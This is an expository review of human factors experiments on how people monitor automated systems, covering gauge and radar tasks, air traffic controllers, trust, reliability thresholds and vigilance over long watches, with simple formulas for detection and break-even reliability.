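Over both pairs, the detection rate was 87.5% with the aid and 90% without it. The aided students took about twice as long to find the early pair, a statistically significant difference. They were only slightly slower on the late pair, which could easily be due to chance. The difference shrank mainly because searching for pairs is tiring and the unaided students slowed down. Their average time for all pairs rose from about 20 seconds in the first hour to about 30 in the second.

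Twenty students per group is too few to rule out a small difference in detection rate. But a gap as large as the 43 percentage points in the gauge task would have produced about eight or nine extra misses of the late pair among the aided students, and there was only one.

The equal rates are surprising because aided students had to find only two pairs by themselves in two hours, while unaided students had one to find every five minutes on average. Rarity alone was evidently not enough to make the aided students miss more. But they still had other things to respond to, since they had to locate each pair the aid announced and keep looking for the Xs.

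The long time limit may also have hidden a difference in detection rate. In the gauge task, responses at 14 and 28 seconds would both count as misses, but here a student could take twice as long as another and still score a detection. The experiment found no gap in detection rate, but it did find one in detection latency early in the session. A few very slow students account for part of that gap. Times for the early pair varied far more among the aided students, with a standard deviation of 19 seconds compared with about 7 for the others.

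Thackray and Touchstone suggested that motivation had kept the aided students alert. They had been told that backing up the computer was an important part of their job, and students in this laboratory usually took such work seriously. After the session, both groups rated their own effort and attentiveness similarly, and both had become much more tired and bored. The researchers warned against applying the result to real control rooms, where an aid might fail far less often and people would work with it for much longer.

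### Adding a tracking task and a fuel task

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman and colleagues, 40 people did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while watching the automated gauges, over four 30-minute sessions. The machine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some people and alternated between the two every 10 minutes for others. Singh's 1997 experiment, from the same laboratory, used 87.5% as the high level and 56.25% as the low one. At the low level, the machine misses seven shifts every 10 minutes that the person has to catch, compared with two at the high level.

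After about 20 minutes, people whose machine had constant reliability were catching about a third of its failures, while people whose machine alternated in reliability were catching about 82%. The detection rate by hand was about 75%, so people monitored worse than they performed by hand only when the machine's reliability was constant.

In another experiment in the same study, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all of the machine's failures, whether its reliability was constant or not. The gauges were the same as before, and the main difference was that people no longer had to track a target or manage fuel. This makes the experiment better evidence about the effect of other work than a comparison with the radar experiment, which had a different display, time limit and instructions from the gauge task.

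However, a detection rate near 100% is too high to show whether people monitored worse than they performed by hand. People who watched only the gauges may have been a few seconds slower than they would have been by hand and still have pressed the key in time. The result shows that they could notice these failures easily, but automation may still have affected how they watched.

The other tasks alone can't account for the gap either. People checking the gauges by hand also had to do the tracking and fuel management tasks, and they still caught about three quarters of the shifts. In Wickens and Kessel's steering experiment, a second task reduced detection by about the same amount whether people were steering or watching, so extra work does not always hurt detection more when people are watching. In the gauge task, detection fell to a third only when people had both other work to do and a machine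 whose reliability stayed constant.

The results with the alternating machine complicate the explanation. People using it had the same other tasks as everyone else, and the gauges were just as automated, yet they caught most of its failures. This may be because it failed more often than a machine that stayed at the high level, averaging four or five failures per block instead of two. But the 1993 experiment also included people whose machine stayed at the low level and failed even more often, and constant reliability still gave worse results overall. How people divide their attention seems to depend on what they have come to expect of the machine, as well as on how much else they have to do.

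Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, repeated the comparison with 80 non-pilots in India, using the same two reliability levels as the 1997 experiment. People with constant high reliability caught about 41% of the failures, and people with alternating reliability caught about 59%. The alternating group also did better in 1993, but the difference here was less than half as large. The study had no manual condition, so it is unknown whether these people would have caught more or fewer than 59% by hand.

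In the 2007 experiment, the people with the alternating machine also gave more false alarms, so some of their advantage may have come from a greater readiness to press the key rather than closer attention. The experimenters also told everyone to pay attention only to the tracking and fuel tasks, although they said that the machine was not fully reliable and that people had to report any failure within 10 seconds. Someone who followed the first instruction would naturally neglect the gauges. Thackray and Touchstone had told their students almost the opposite, that catching the computer's failures was an important part of the job. Differences in what people were told to treat as important may therefore partly explain why some experiments find a gap and others do not.

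Time on the task also matters. In the 2007 experiment, detection fell by 23% to 40% over the hour in the groups with constant reliability, but by only about 5% with alternating reliability. In the 1993 experiment, too, the difference took about 20 minutes to appear. This delay suggests that people checked the gauges at first and gradually stopped. If the extra work had left them too little attention for the gauges, they should have done badly from the first minute.

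### Why attention moves to the manual tasks

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives the usual explanation, which is that people move attention away from an automated task when manual tasks compete for it. In the gauge task, people have reason to do this. If they look away from the tracking display, the target drifts off centre, and they see the error when they look back. The fuel tanks also need regular adjustment. But people who look away from the automated gauges usually lose nothing, because the machine catches most of the shifts. Even when it misses one, they may never find out.

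A person working the gauges by hand has something to report far more often than a person monitoring the automation, and sees the display respond to each correct key press, which gives them a steady reason to keep looking.

There are two ways in which a loss of attention could lower the detection rate. The person may not look at the gauge while the fault is present, or may look at it without noticing that anything is wrong. As a formula,

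detection rate = chance of looking in time × chance of noticing after looking.

A drop from four or five looks a minute to two would be enough to produce the entire gap between the manual and automated detection rates in the gauge task. This assumes that a person glances at the gauges at regular intervals and always notices a shifted pointer. A shift lasts 10 seconds, so a person who looks every 13 seconds will catch about 75% of the shifts, which is the manual rate, and a person who looks every 31 seconds will catch about 32%, which is the automated rate.

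With a 90-second limit, as in the radar experiment, both people would catch every fault, but the one who looked less often would take about 9 seconds longer on average. Looking less often can therefore produce a large gap in detection rates in one experiment and only a modest delay in another. These figures only illustrate how much the time limit matters, because real people do not look at regular intervals and may need more than one glance at a wandering pointer to detect a fault.

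The detection rate could also fall from 75% to 32% if people looked just as often but noticed fewer of the shifts. The scores alone don't show which explanation is correct.

### Whether the other tasks benefit

If attention moves from the automated task to the manual ones, people should get better at the manual ones. An experiment in Morrison's collection supports this. Twenty-four non-pilots did the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks by hand for 10 minutes. A machine then took over one of the tasks for 10 minutes, and then they did all three by hand again. Performance on the other two tasks improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the machine took over the gauges, and by about half a standard deviation when it took over the fuel task.

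Practice probably explains some of this improvement. The automated period always came after the first manual one, and people were slightly better in the final manual period than in the first. The improvement also became smaller over the four sessions. Still, one would expect this pattern if automation frees some attention and people use it for the remaining work.

*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* reports a similar benefit in 11 qualified pilots. When automation took over a target-finding task, the pilots tracked more accurately and responded faster in a separate monitoring task they still did by hand. Automation can therefore help people monitor a task if it takes over a different one and leaves them in charge of the one they are monitoring.

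Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people divide a fixed supply of attention between tasks. In the 1997 experiment, Singh found no sign that people who neglected the gauges did better on the other tasks. That experiment had only 12 participants, six for each kind of reliability, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. But in the 2007 experiment, which had 80 participants, Singh and colleagues again found no gain. People whose automation had constant reliability caught fewer failures than people whose automation had alternating reliability, but they were no better at tracking or managing fuel.

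One possible reason is that more attention doesn't always improve performance. A person who already keeps the target near the centre may look at it more often without tracking it any better. Another is that people used the time to relax. In the 2007 experiment, people's ratings of their mental effort fell from 74 out of 100 before the hour to 67 after it, and they also found the work less demanding. Practice could also have made the work feel easier, and the experiment had no manual group to show how much of the change was due to automation. But if people were making less effort, they would monitor the gauges less well without doing any better at the other tasks.

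Early work in the US Navy programme also suggests that people do more than divide up a fixed supply of attention. Morrison and his colleagues made a tracking task harder by speeding up the target, and expected people to do worse at a second task, sorting items into two categories. Instead, people sorted better and tracked no worse. The researchers thought that people had changed the way they tracked, perhaps by no longer trying to follow every movement. They concluded that it was better to think of simultaneous tasks as one complicated task in which people choose where to put their effort, and they thought people tended to choose the easier or more rewarding parts.

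Competing demands on attention plausibly explain why people operating a joystick neglect gauges that rarely show anything useful. But nobody can predict how much they will neglect the gauges just by adding up the demands of the tasks.

### Controllers who looked at the radar less

Researchers can test the first part of the formula by recording where people look. Some of the most useful recordings come from experiments with professional air traffic controllers on Free Flight, a proposal under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would watch the traffic and step in only in an emergency.

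Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, first studied the effects of this change of role without any computer aid. Fourteen controllers handled simulated traffic under two conditions. In one, they looked for pairs of aircraft that were going to come too close and gave the pilots instructions to keep them apart. In the other, they only clicked a button when they noticed such a pair. Both conditions used the same traffic patterns, with routes and call signs changed so that the controllers would not recognise them. Some scenarios had about 11 aircraft on the screen and others about 17.

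The controllers missed about 15% of the conflicts in the lighter traffic and 65% in the heavier traffic. Whether they were controlling or only watching made no reliable difference to these figures, but they noticed conflicts earlier when they were in control, giving an average of 251 seconds' notice compared with 197 when they were watching. All of this difference came from the heavy traffic, in which they noticed conflicts almost two minutes later when they were only watching.

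This finding is compatible with the results from the gauge task, even though controllers who were only watching had no manual task to distract them and, if anything, had less to do than when they were in control. The 17 aircraft compete with one another for attention in much the same way as several tasks do. A controller who is giving instructions has to look at the aircraft concerned, but one who is only watching has no particular reason to look at one aircraft before another.

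Another possible explanation is closer to what happens to people who give up steering. A controller who has just told a pilot to climb knows where that aircraft is going. In a memory test, the controllers recalled about 17% of the altitudes after controlling the traffic and 6% after only watching it. Both figures are low and the difference was not quite statistically significant, but it suggests that people in control also had more knowledge to work from. The controllers rated their workload about the same in both roles, so feeling overloaded probably did not cause the delay. The watchers were also monitoring pilots rather than a machine, and people may trust the two differently.

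Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a computer aid that pointed out conflicts. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better with it and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

The eye movements help to explain why. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less with the aid than without it. Metzger's dissertation, *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (2001), which covers three simulations with professional controllers, also uses eye movements to explain why they did better by hand once the automation became unreliable. Eye movements are more direct evidence than the gauge experiments of the 1990s provided, because researchers then had to guess from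 detection scores how often people had looked.

The evidence comes from only one conflict, so each controller provides very little information, and chance could have a large effect on who missed it. The experimenters also did not control how often each controller looked at the radar. Controllers who looked less may have differed in other ways, for example by trusting the aid more or thinking less about the traffic. But the attention explanation predicts reduced looking, and this reduction appeared in professional controllers.

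A controller also has good reason to look less at the radar when an aid is working well. The lower workload in the first experiment is one of the benefits designers want from such an aid. People who save effort by checking less will sometimes miss a failure. Whether checking less is a mistake depends on how often the aid fails and how much harm a missed conflict would do.

### Looking without noticing

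In the early experiments, the gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the centre, so someone tracking the target had to look away from it to check the gauges. If people missed pointer shifts only because they did not look at the gauges, moving the gauges closer to the manual tasks should help.

Moving the gauges to the centre did not solve the problem in Singh's 1997 experiment. Twelve non-pilots did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while watching for the machine's failures, in four 30-minute sessions over two days. As in the earlier study, they were poor at catching failures when the machine's reliability was constant and much better when it alternated.

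In the same year, Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking display, so that a person looking at the target was also looking at the gauges, but the monitoring gap remained. In their review of the earlier work, Singh and colleagues also describe an experiment with gauges on top of the tracking task, and conclude that the gauges' location was not the main influence on whether people missed the failures.

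The 11 pilots in the task relocation experiment also did no better when the experimenters moved the display of an automated task next to a similar task they were doing by hand. The researchers had expected this to improve performance and reduce workload. The experiment measured how well pilots did their tasks, not how many automation failures they caught, so it is only indirect evidence about the gap. But it suggests that moving displays has less effect than designers might hope.

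Position may still matter. Groups of six or 12 people are too small to rule out a moderate improvement, and a display that someone has to turn around to see would surely be worse than one in front of them. But if the distance between the displays were the main cause of the gap in performance, putting one on top of the other should have removed most of that gap.

The overlay makes the second part of the formula more important. People can look at something and fail to notice it because their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. This can easily happen in the gauge task, because a person has to watch a wandering pointer for a moment to judge the middle of its movement. Someone who is trying to keep a target centred can see the pointer move without making that judgment.

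The radar experiment contains a hint of the same thing. Thackray and Touchstone used the time students took to notice the three Xs as a measure of how actively they scanned the screen. Aided and unaided students noticed the Xs equally quickly, and neither group slowed down over the two hours. Since the Xs appeared exactly where the altitudes had been, the aided students probably looked at the altitudes about as often as the unaided students. Yet they took twice as long to find the early pair of aircraft at the same altitude. They may have read the numbers without comparing them, because the computer usually did the comparing.

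This interpretation is uncertain, since Thackray and Touchstone did not record eye movements, and students might have noticed the three Xs out of the corner of an eye. It does fit their finding, though, that the unaided students became slower to find pairs as they grew tired, but no slower to notice the Xs. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that long periods of watching mainly affect the detection of things people have to work out, and have little effect on the detection of things they can simply see.

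Counting how often people look at an automated task will therefore underestimate how much attention they have withdrawn from it. An eye tracker will record the change if a controller starts glancing at the radar half as often. But if a person still glances at every gauge and no longer judges whether the pointer has shifted, the eye movements will be the same as before, and the only sign of the change will be the failures the person misses.

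## How the automation's reliability changes monitoring

People may learn from a machine's record how reliable it is, and check it only as much as that record seems to require. Someone who has seen a machine catch fifty faults in a row, for example, has some reason to stop looking for the next one. If so, people should check less after each success and more after a failure they notice, and they should watch a machine with a bad record almost as closely as they would watch the gauges without it. The evidence for the effect of failures is fairly good, but the evidence for the other two predictions is weaker.

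### How a machine's record could change checking

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe this learning as two feedback loops. When a machine gives correct results, people trust it more and put less effort into checking it. Because the machine is usually right, nothing bad happens when they check less, which reinforces the habit. When the machine fails, trust drops and people check more. Manzey and colleagues expected failures to have a much stronger effect than successes, because earlier research had found that a single failure could reduce trust considerably.

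A simple rule from the psychology of learning, the delta rule, would produce the same imbalance. After each event, the person moves their estimate of the machine's reliability part of the way towards what has just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a is the speed of learning. If the estimate is 0.90 and a is 0.1, another success raises the estimate only to 0.91, but a failure lowers it to 0.81. Returning to 0.90 then takes about six successes in a row. The failure has a larger effect because it was more surprising, so the estimate can recover slowly even if people aren't especially unforgiving.

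However, people can learn only from the failures they notice. In the gauge task, the red light shows them every success, but a shift that both the machine and the person miss leaves no trace. If r is the machine's reliability and d is the person's detection rate for its failures, the reliability the person sees is

apparent reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)d).

To a person who catches a third of its failures, a machine that is 87.5% reliable appears about 95% reliable. A machine that is only 56.25% reliable appears about 80% reliable. People who watch closely see more failures and so have more reason to keep watching, while those who have stopped looking get little evidence that they should start again.

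### Detection at high and low reliability

May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied the automation's reliability in a 1993 experiment. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, but still did worse than when they performed the task by hand.

People would understandably neglect a machine that rarely fails. It is harder to explain why they would still do worse than by hand when it fails often, since they then have many faults to find and plenty of reason to check. This may be partly because they miss many of the failures and so think the machine is better than it is. People may also look less closely at a task once it is mainly the machine's job, however badly the machine does it.

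Later experiments support the basic effect of reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the gauge experiment in 2004 and found that reliability had a statistically significant effect on how well people detected failures. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots on automation with low, moderate or high reliability, after 10 minutes of manual practice and either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation. People detected failures worst when reliability was high and constant. Their ratings of mental workload also fell over the session in this condition, which is consistent with putting less effort into checking.

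In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught about 82% of the failures when the automation's reliability alternated. Average reliability alone can't explain this, because with the levels from Singh's 1997 experiment, the alternating machine is about 72% reliable on average, which is between the reliabilities of the two constant machines.

People may check a machine more when they cannot predict how well it will work in the next ten minutes. They may also have noticed the sudden increase in failures each time reliability dropped. The alternating machine appears about 76% reliable to someone who catches 82% of its failures, slightly worse than the 80% they would see with the constant machine that is really much less reliable. This could help explain why people kept watching the alternating machine, but not why they started watching it more closely.

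How often people catch a machine's errors also depends on whether it misses faults or reports ones that aren't there. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They failed to notice the machine's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a missed fault produces no signal to draw attention. Two machines that are both 85% reliable could therefore leave very different numbers of errors uncorrected if one mostly misses faults and the other mostly raises false alarms.

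### The effect of the first failure

If people learn from the automation's failures, they should handle the first one much worse than later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. Rovira and colleagues reported it in 2007 in a simulated military command task, but Wickens and colleagues did not find it in a 2000 study.

Manzey and colleagues directly tested the effect of an earlier failure. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, a computer aid diagnosed the cause and, if the student agreed, carried out the repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and other readings. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

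Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The numbers are small, but the difference was statistically significant. In the groups that received 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen an early failure also checked more of the readings they needed (97% compared with 92%), and this difference lasted throughout the roughly two-hour session.

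The experiment did not support the idea that successes gradually make people careless. Among students who had not seen an earlier failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference was not significant, and the researchers had expected the opposite pattern. Students also did not check significantly less as the session went on. A few hours may be too short for such a habit to develop, or the students may already have trusted the aid when they began.

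Accepting a wrong diagnosis is automation bias, so this result doesn't measure the monitoring gap directly. Students also found out when they had approved the wrong repair, because the warning light stayed red and they had to find the real cause. In the gauge task, a missed failure has no such consequence, and people became worse at detecting failures even though they kept encountering them. A first failure probably improves monitoring only if the person finds out about it.

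Two recent driving studies also suggest that people learn from problems they can see. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested 45 drivers across two simulator studies, with five drives each. In the first study the car normally handled everything, while in the second it sometimes announced that it could not continue and asked the driver to take over. Both studies also included a failure in which the system appeared to be working but did not respond properly to the traffic. Nkusi and colleagues concluded that experience of the announced limits helped drivers keep watching and intervene better. This is weaker evidence than a single randomised experiment would provide, because it compares separate studies with different drivers.

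### How large a decline people notice

A machine may also become less reliable without obviously failing. Someone who has worked with it for a while then has to decide whether a few extra errors are due to chance or a sign that something has changed.

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far an aid's reliability had to fall before people reported it. Sixty people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. In training, the aid was either 75% or 90% reliable. Over the next 100 decisions, its reliability stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points, and people pressed a "Failure" button when they thought it had become worse. From these reports, Tan and colleagues estimated the decline at which a person had an even chance of pressing the button.

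| Decisions so far | Decline needed from 75% | Decline needed from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

After 80 or more decisions, people needed a larger decline in the aid's reliability to notice it if the aid had started at 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that high early reliability makes people more likely to dismiss the first extra errors as chance.

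But people who started with the better aid were not necessarily less able to tell a decline from no decline. People with the less reliable aid were readier to press the button whether or not anything had changed, which reflects a lower threshold for reporting rather than better judgment. In the fitted curves, when reliability had not changed, the chance of a report after 100 decisions was about 31% for a typical person whose aid started at 75%, but only 9% for one whose aid started at 90%. With a ten-point decline, the chances were 91% and 94%.

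People with the better aid may have been able to tell the difference more clearly because the decline was larger relative to the original error rate. A fall in reliability from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, from 10 to 20 in every 100 decisions. A fall from 75% to 65% raises it from 25 to 35, a smaller proportional change that is harder to distinguish from chance. People are slow to report a small decline in a reliable machine, but this caution also helps them avoid many false reports.

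These people had instructions to look for a decline, and they checked every decision as they went. An operator who expects the machine to stay the same and looks at only some of its decisions would probably take longer to notice one.

### Trust and checking

Researchers often attribute poor monitoring to too much trust in the machine. If trust controls how much people check, they should check less when they report more trust, but often they don't. Reported trust here usually means an answer to a question such as "How much do you trust the system at the moment?"

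Manzey and colleagues found that students' trust in the aid fell sharply after its early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even after it recovered, the students still checked nearly all the readings they needed.

In *How Can I Trust You*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that drivers watched the road more while an automated car was failing, but this extra watching stopped as soon as the failure ended, when their trust in the car was still low. Forty people drove a simulated automated car while they could watch videos on a tablet. On the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Drivers' trust fell as soon as the car failed and recovered over time. The researchers had expected the extra watching to fade slowly.

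The difference may come from how much trouble checking was and how much people gained from it. The students with the life-support system could check a diagnosis with a few clicks, and had learned that a wrong repair would leave them with more work. The drivers had to stop watching a video to check, and a swerve was obvious enough that they could expect to notice the next one anyway. In both cases, a trust rating is a poor measure of whether checking was worth the trouble.

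Other studies give mixed results on whether trust is related to monitoring. Merritt and colleagues cite one in which people who trusted the machine more monitored it less effectively. Ebinger and colleagues list three driving studies that found a correlation between trust and monitoring, and two that did not. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's trust depended on the aid's initial reliability but did not follow later changes, although their performance did. The experiment measured the share of correct answers people gave with the aid, not how many of the aid's failures they caught, so their scores could have followed its reliability simply because they accepted its advice.

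People may also check a machine more or less than their trust in it would suggest. Those who distrust it may neglect it because they have other things to do, and those who trust it completely may check it because the rules require it or because a single failure would be disastrous.

Merritt and colleagues gave 475 people an online questionnaire to try to separate attitudes to monitoring from trust. Some questions were about trust in machines generally, and others were about whether people should monitor automation when they are busy. People also said how often they would check the automation in several imaginary situations. Only the answers about monitoring were significantly related to how often people said they would check, with a correlation of moderate size (0.42). This suggests that asking about general trust is a poor substitute for asking about monitoring. But all the data were self-reported,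 and people may not behave as they say they would.

Counting the readings people open could miss an effect of trust on how carefully they read the display. In the life-support experiment, five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to reject it. A count of clicks would class these five as careful, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen.

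Trust may still influence monitoring. When Ebinger and colleagues made a drive riskier with heavy rain, slight swerves and the possible loss of money, drivers reported less trust, watched the road more and took control more often. But the risk could have affected their trust and their behaviour separately. The risky drive always came after the safer one, so experience may also explain some of the change. Trust ratings can show what people think of a machine, but they don't reliably predict whether people will catch its failures.

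### What the gap costs the person and machine together

Poor monitoring matters less if the machine leaves few faults for the person to find. Let m be the detection rate under manual control. The machine catches a share r of all faults, and the person catches a share d of the rest, so together they catch

r + (1 − r)d.

With r = 0.88, d = 0.33 and m = 0.75, this is about 0.92, well above the manual rate despite the gap. The pair does exactly as well as the person alone when r + (1 − r)d = m, which gives

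r = (m − d) / (1 − d).

With the same values of m and d, this break-even reliability is about 0.63. The table applies the calculation to the machines in the gauge task. It uses the reliability levels from Singh's 1997 experiment, the approximate detection rates from 1993, and the assumption that people caught a third of the failures at both constant levels.

| Machine | Reliability | Failures the person catches | Faults the pair catches |
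|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 33% | 92% |
| Constant, low | 56% | 33% | 71% |
| Alternating | 72% on average | 82% | 95% |

A person working alone would catch 75%, so the machine with constant low reliability makes the result slightly worse. The alternating machine gives the best result, even though it fails more than twice as often as the one with constant high reliability. The gain from a more reliable machine can be lost if people respond by watching it much less, but this doesn't mean that engineers should make machines less reliable.

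The break-even formula assumes that d is the same at every level of reliability, which May and colleagues' results contradict. If people catch more failures when the machine is less reliable, the constant, low-reliability machine may not worsen performance. People would need to catch only 43% of its failures for the person and machine together to match manual control.

In terms of faults caught, a machine more reliable than the person cannot make the result worse than manual work, however badly the person monitors it. Even if people stopped looking altogether, so that d was zero, the pair would still catch as many faults as the machine did, and the break-even reliability would equal the manual detection rate, 0.75.

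The calculation also treats every missed fault as equally harmful. Suppose a machine would miss 12 of every 100 faults, and each of those 12 does k units of harm if nobody catches it, while any other missed fault does one unit. A person working alone misses a quarter of both kinds, for a total harm of 22 + 3k. With the machine, the person misses about eight of the 12 more harmful faults, for a total of 8k. Automation is then worse if k is greater than about 4.4. That could easily happen if the machine handles routine problems well but fails in unusual emergencies.

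The calculation also leaves out the harm from false alarms and any benefit to the person's other tasks. It assumes that the faults the machine misses are no harder for a person to see than the others. This is reasonable in the gauge task, because the experimenters chose in advance which shifts the machine would miss. A real machine may miss a fault because the evidence is poor, in which case the person may struggle to see it too.

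### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Stephen Dixon used earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an automated aid must be to help people. They found 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people with and without an imperfect aid. They usually scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

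Wickens and Dixon's figure is close to the break-even figure of 0.63 from the gauge task, but the two don't measure quite the same thing. Wickens and Dixon also counted an aid as correct when it gave no alert and nothing was wrong, which the reliability figures for the gauge task did not. Some of their comparisons measured how well people did a second task, which the break-even calculation doesn't include.

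*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis more precisely by measuring how much better or worse people did with each aid, not only whether the difference was significant. It estimated the threshold at 0.65, but with a much wider confidence interval, from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

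Only two of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analysed found that people did worse with an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a threshold. They excluded Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 gauge experiment because they did not consider its manual condition comparable enough with its automated ones. The same objection applies to the break-even figure of 0.63, which depends on comparing those conditions.

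An aid's measured reliability can depend on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues studied a system that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was above their 65% threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below it if they counted none of them. Many of those pairs were too far apart to concern a controller, so correctly ignoring them was easy.

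The thresholds are consistent with a later experiment. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's ability to distinguish signals from noise, but the 60% aid did not. They tested no aid between 60% and 85%, so the experiment can't show where in that range an aid begins to help.

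*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at a reliability of about 0.75. It notes that people rely less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but may keep depending on it even when they would do better to ignore it. One reason may be that they don't notice the decline. In the inspection experiment by Tan and colleagues, after 40 decisions, an aid had to become about ten points less reliable before people had an even chance of reporting that anything had changed.

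## Rare failures and time on watch

The machines in most of these experiments failed far more often than anyone would accept in an aircraft. Even a gauge monitor that is 87.5% reliable misses about 12 shifts an hour. By contrast, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) refers to systems that fail once every 10 million hours of use. People may watch a machine quite differently if they have never seen it fail, so the early results might not apply outside the laboratory.

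This criticism doesn't establish whether the early experiments overstated or understated the gap. Frequent failures might keep people alert, in which case monitoring would be worse in real systems, where failures are rarer. But experiments with realistically rare failures are hard to interpret, because people miss rare signals even without automation, and a rare failure usually comes after a long wait. People could miss it because of the automation, the rarity of the failure or the time they have spent watching.

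### How rarity and time lower detection

When faults are rare, an ambiguous sign of one is more likely to be false. Suppose a pointer moves in a way that is 20 times as likely in a faulty gauge as in a normal one. If one in ten of the readings a person checks is faulty, this one has about a 69% chance of being faulty. If only one in 1,000 is faulty, the chance is about 2%. Someone who reports a fault only when it is more likely than not would report this one in the first case but not in the second, despite looking at the gauge just as carefully. That person would miss a larger share of faults when they are rare, but would also give fewer false alarms.

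Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Manly and colleagues in which people detected a much larger share of signals when signals were more likely. This can happen without automation. People may change how much evidence they want before they respond, lose attention, or both.

People also get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. An experimenter can separate this from the effect of rarity by including one fault per session and placing it early in some sessions and late in others. The fault is then equally rare in every session, and only the wait before it differs.

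### One failure in half an hour

In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman ran a study in which the automation failed only once in each 30-minute session. They divided 36 students into three groups. One group did tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand while watching the automated gauges, another only watched the gauges, and the third did only a simple visual vigilance task. The failure came in either the first ten minutes or the last ten.

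Molloy and Parasuraman compared the results with a five-minute block of manual practice, which also contained one fault.

| Group | Detection rate in practice | Detection rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks together | 83% | 58% |
| Gauges only | 100% | 88% |
| Simple visual task | 83% | 42% |

In two of the three groups, more students caught an early failure than a late one. Among those who watched only the gauges, the fall was not statistically significant. Molloy and Parasuraman concluded that the monitoring gap occurs even when the automation fails only once.

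The comparison is fairer than the one in the earlier gauge experiments, where people had far more faults to find by hand. But it makes only the number of faults equal. One fault in five minutes is six times the rate of one fault in 30 minutes, and the students had far less time to become tired or bored during practice. The fall from practice to test therefore has two parts:

total fall = (detection in short manual practice − detection in a long manual session) + (detection in a long manual session − detection in a long automated session).

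The total drop in detection combines the effect of a longer watch with a rarer fault and the gap that automation adds. Molloy and Parasuraman had no long manual session, so they could measure only the total, which was 25 percentage points in the three-task group. If half an hour of manual work with a single fault would have lowered detection by 10 points, automation added 15, but if it would have lowered detection by 25, automation added nothing.

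The practice block also always came first, which could have raised its scores because the students were fresh, or lowered them because they were still learning the task. The groups were small, probably 12 students each judging by the percentages, with one early and one late session per student. The 58% would then be 14 failures out of 24, and a single student would change a group's practice score by eight points.

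The students in the gauges-only group watched the same gauges for the same half hour and still caught most of the failures, which is some evidence that time and rarity do not fully explain the misses. However, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand for half an hour may tire people faster than only watching gauges, and the simple visual task shows that detection can fall steeply even with no other work. The experiment is good evidence that people often miss a failure even when the automation fails only once in half an hour, but much weaker evidence that they would have caught more by hand over the same period.

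### Near-perfect automation

In two studies, Bailey and Scerbo (2007), *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. People monitored worse when the automation was more reliable, and realistic levels of reliability impaired their monitoring severely. They also did worse with displays that took more mental work to check.

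In the second study of Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, the automation failed just once across three sessions. People kept getting worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience with them, especially on the more demanding displays. This decline across sessions fits better with people learning that the displays rarely need checking than with a vigilance decrement alone, since people can recover their vigilance between sessions.

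That is evidence about the effect of reliability and experience, but Bailey and Scerbo compare levels of reliability and types of display. They do not compare people using the automation with people looking for the same rare failure unaided. A person who worked by hand through three sessions with one fault might also have missed it.
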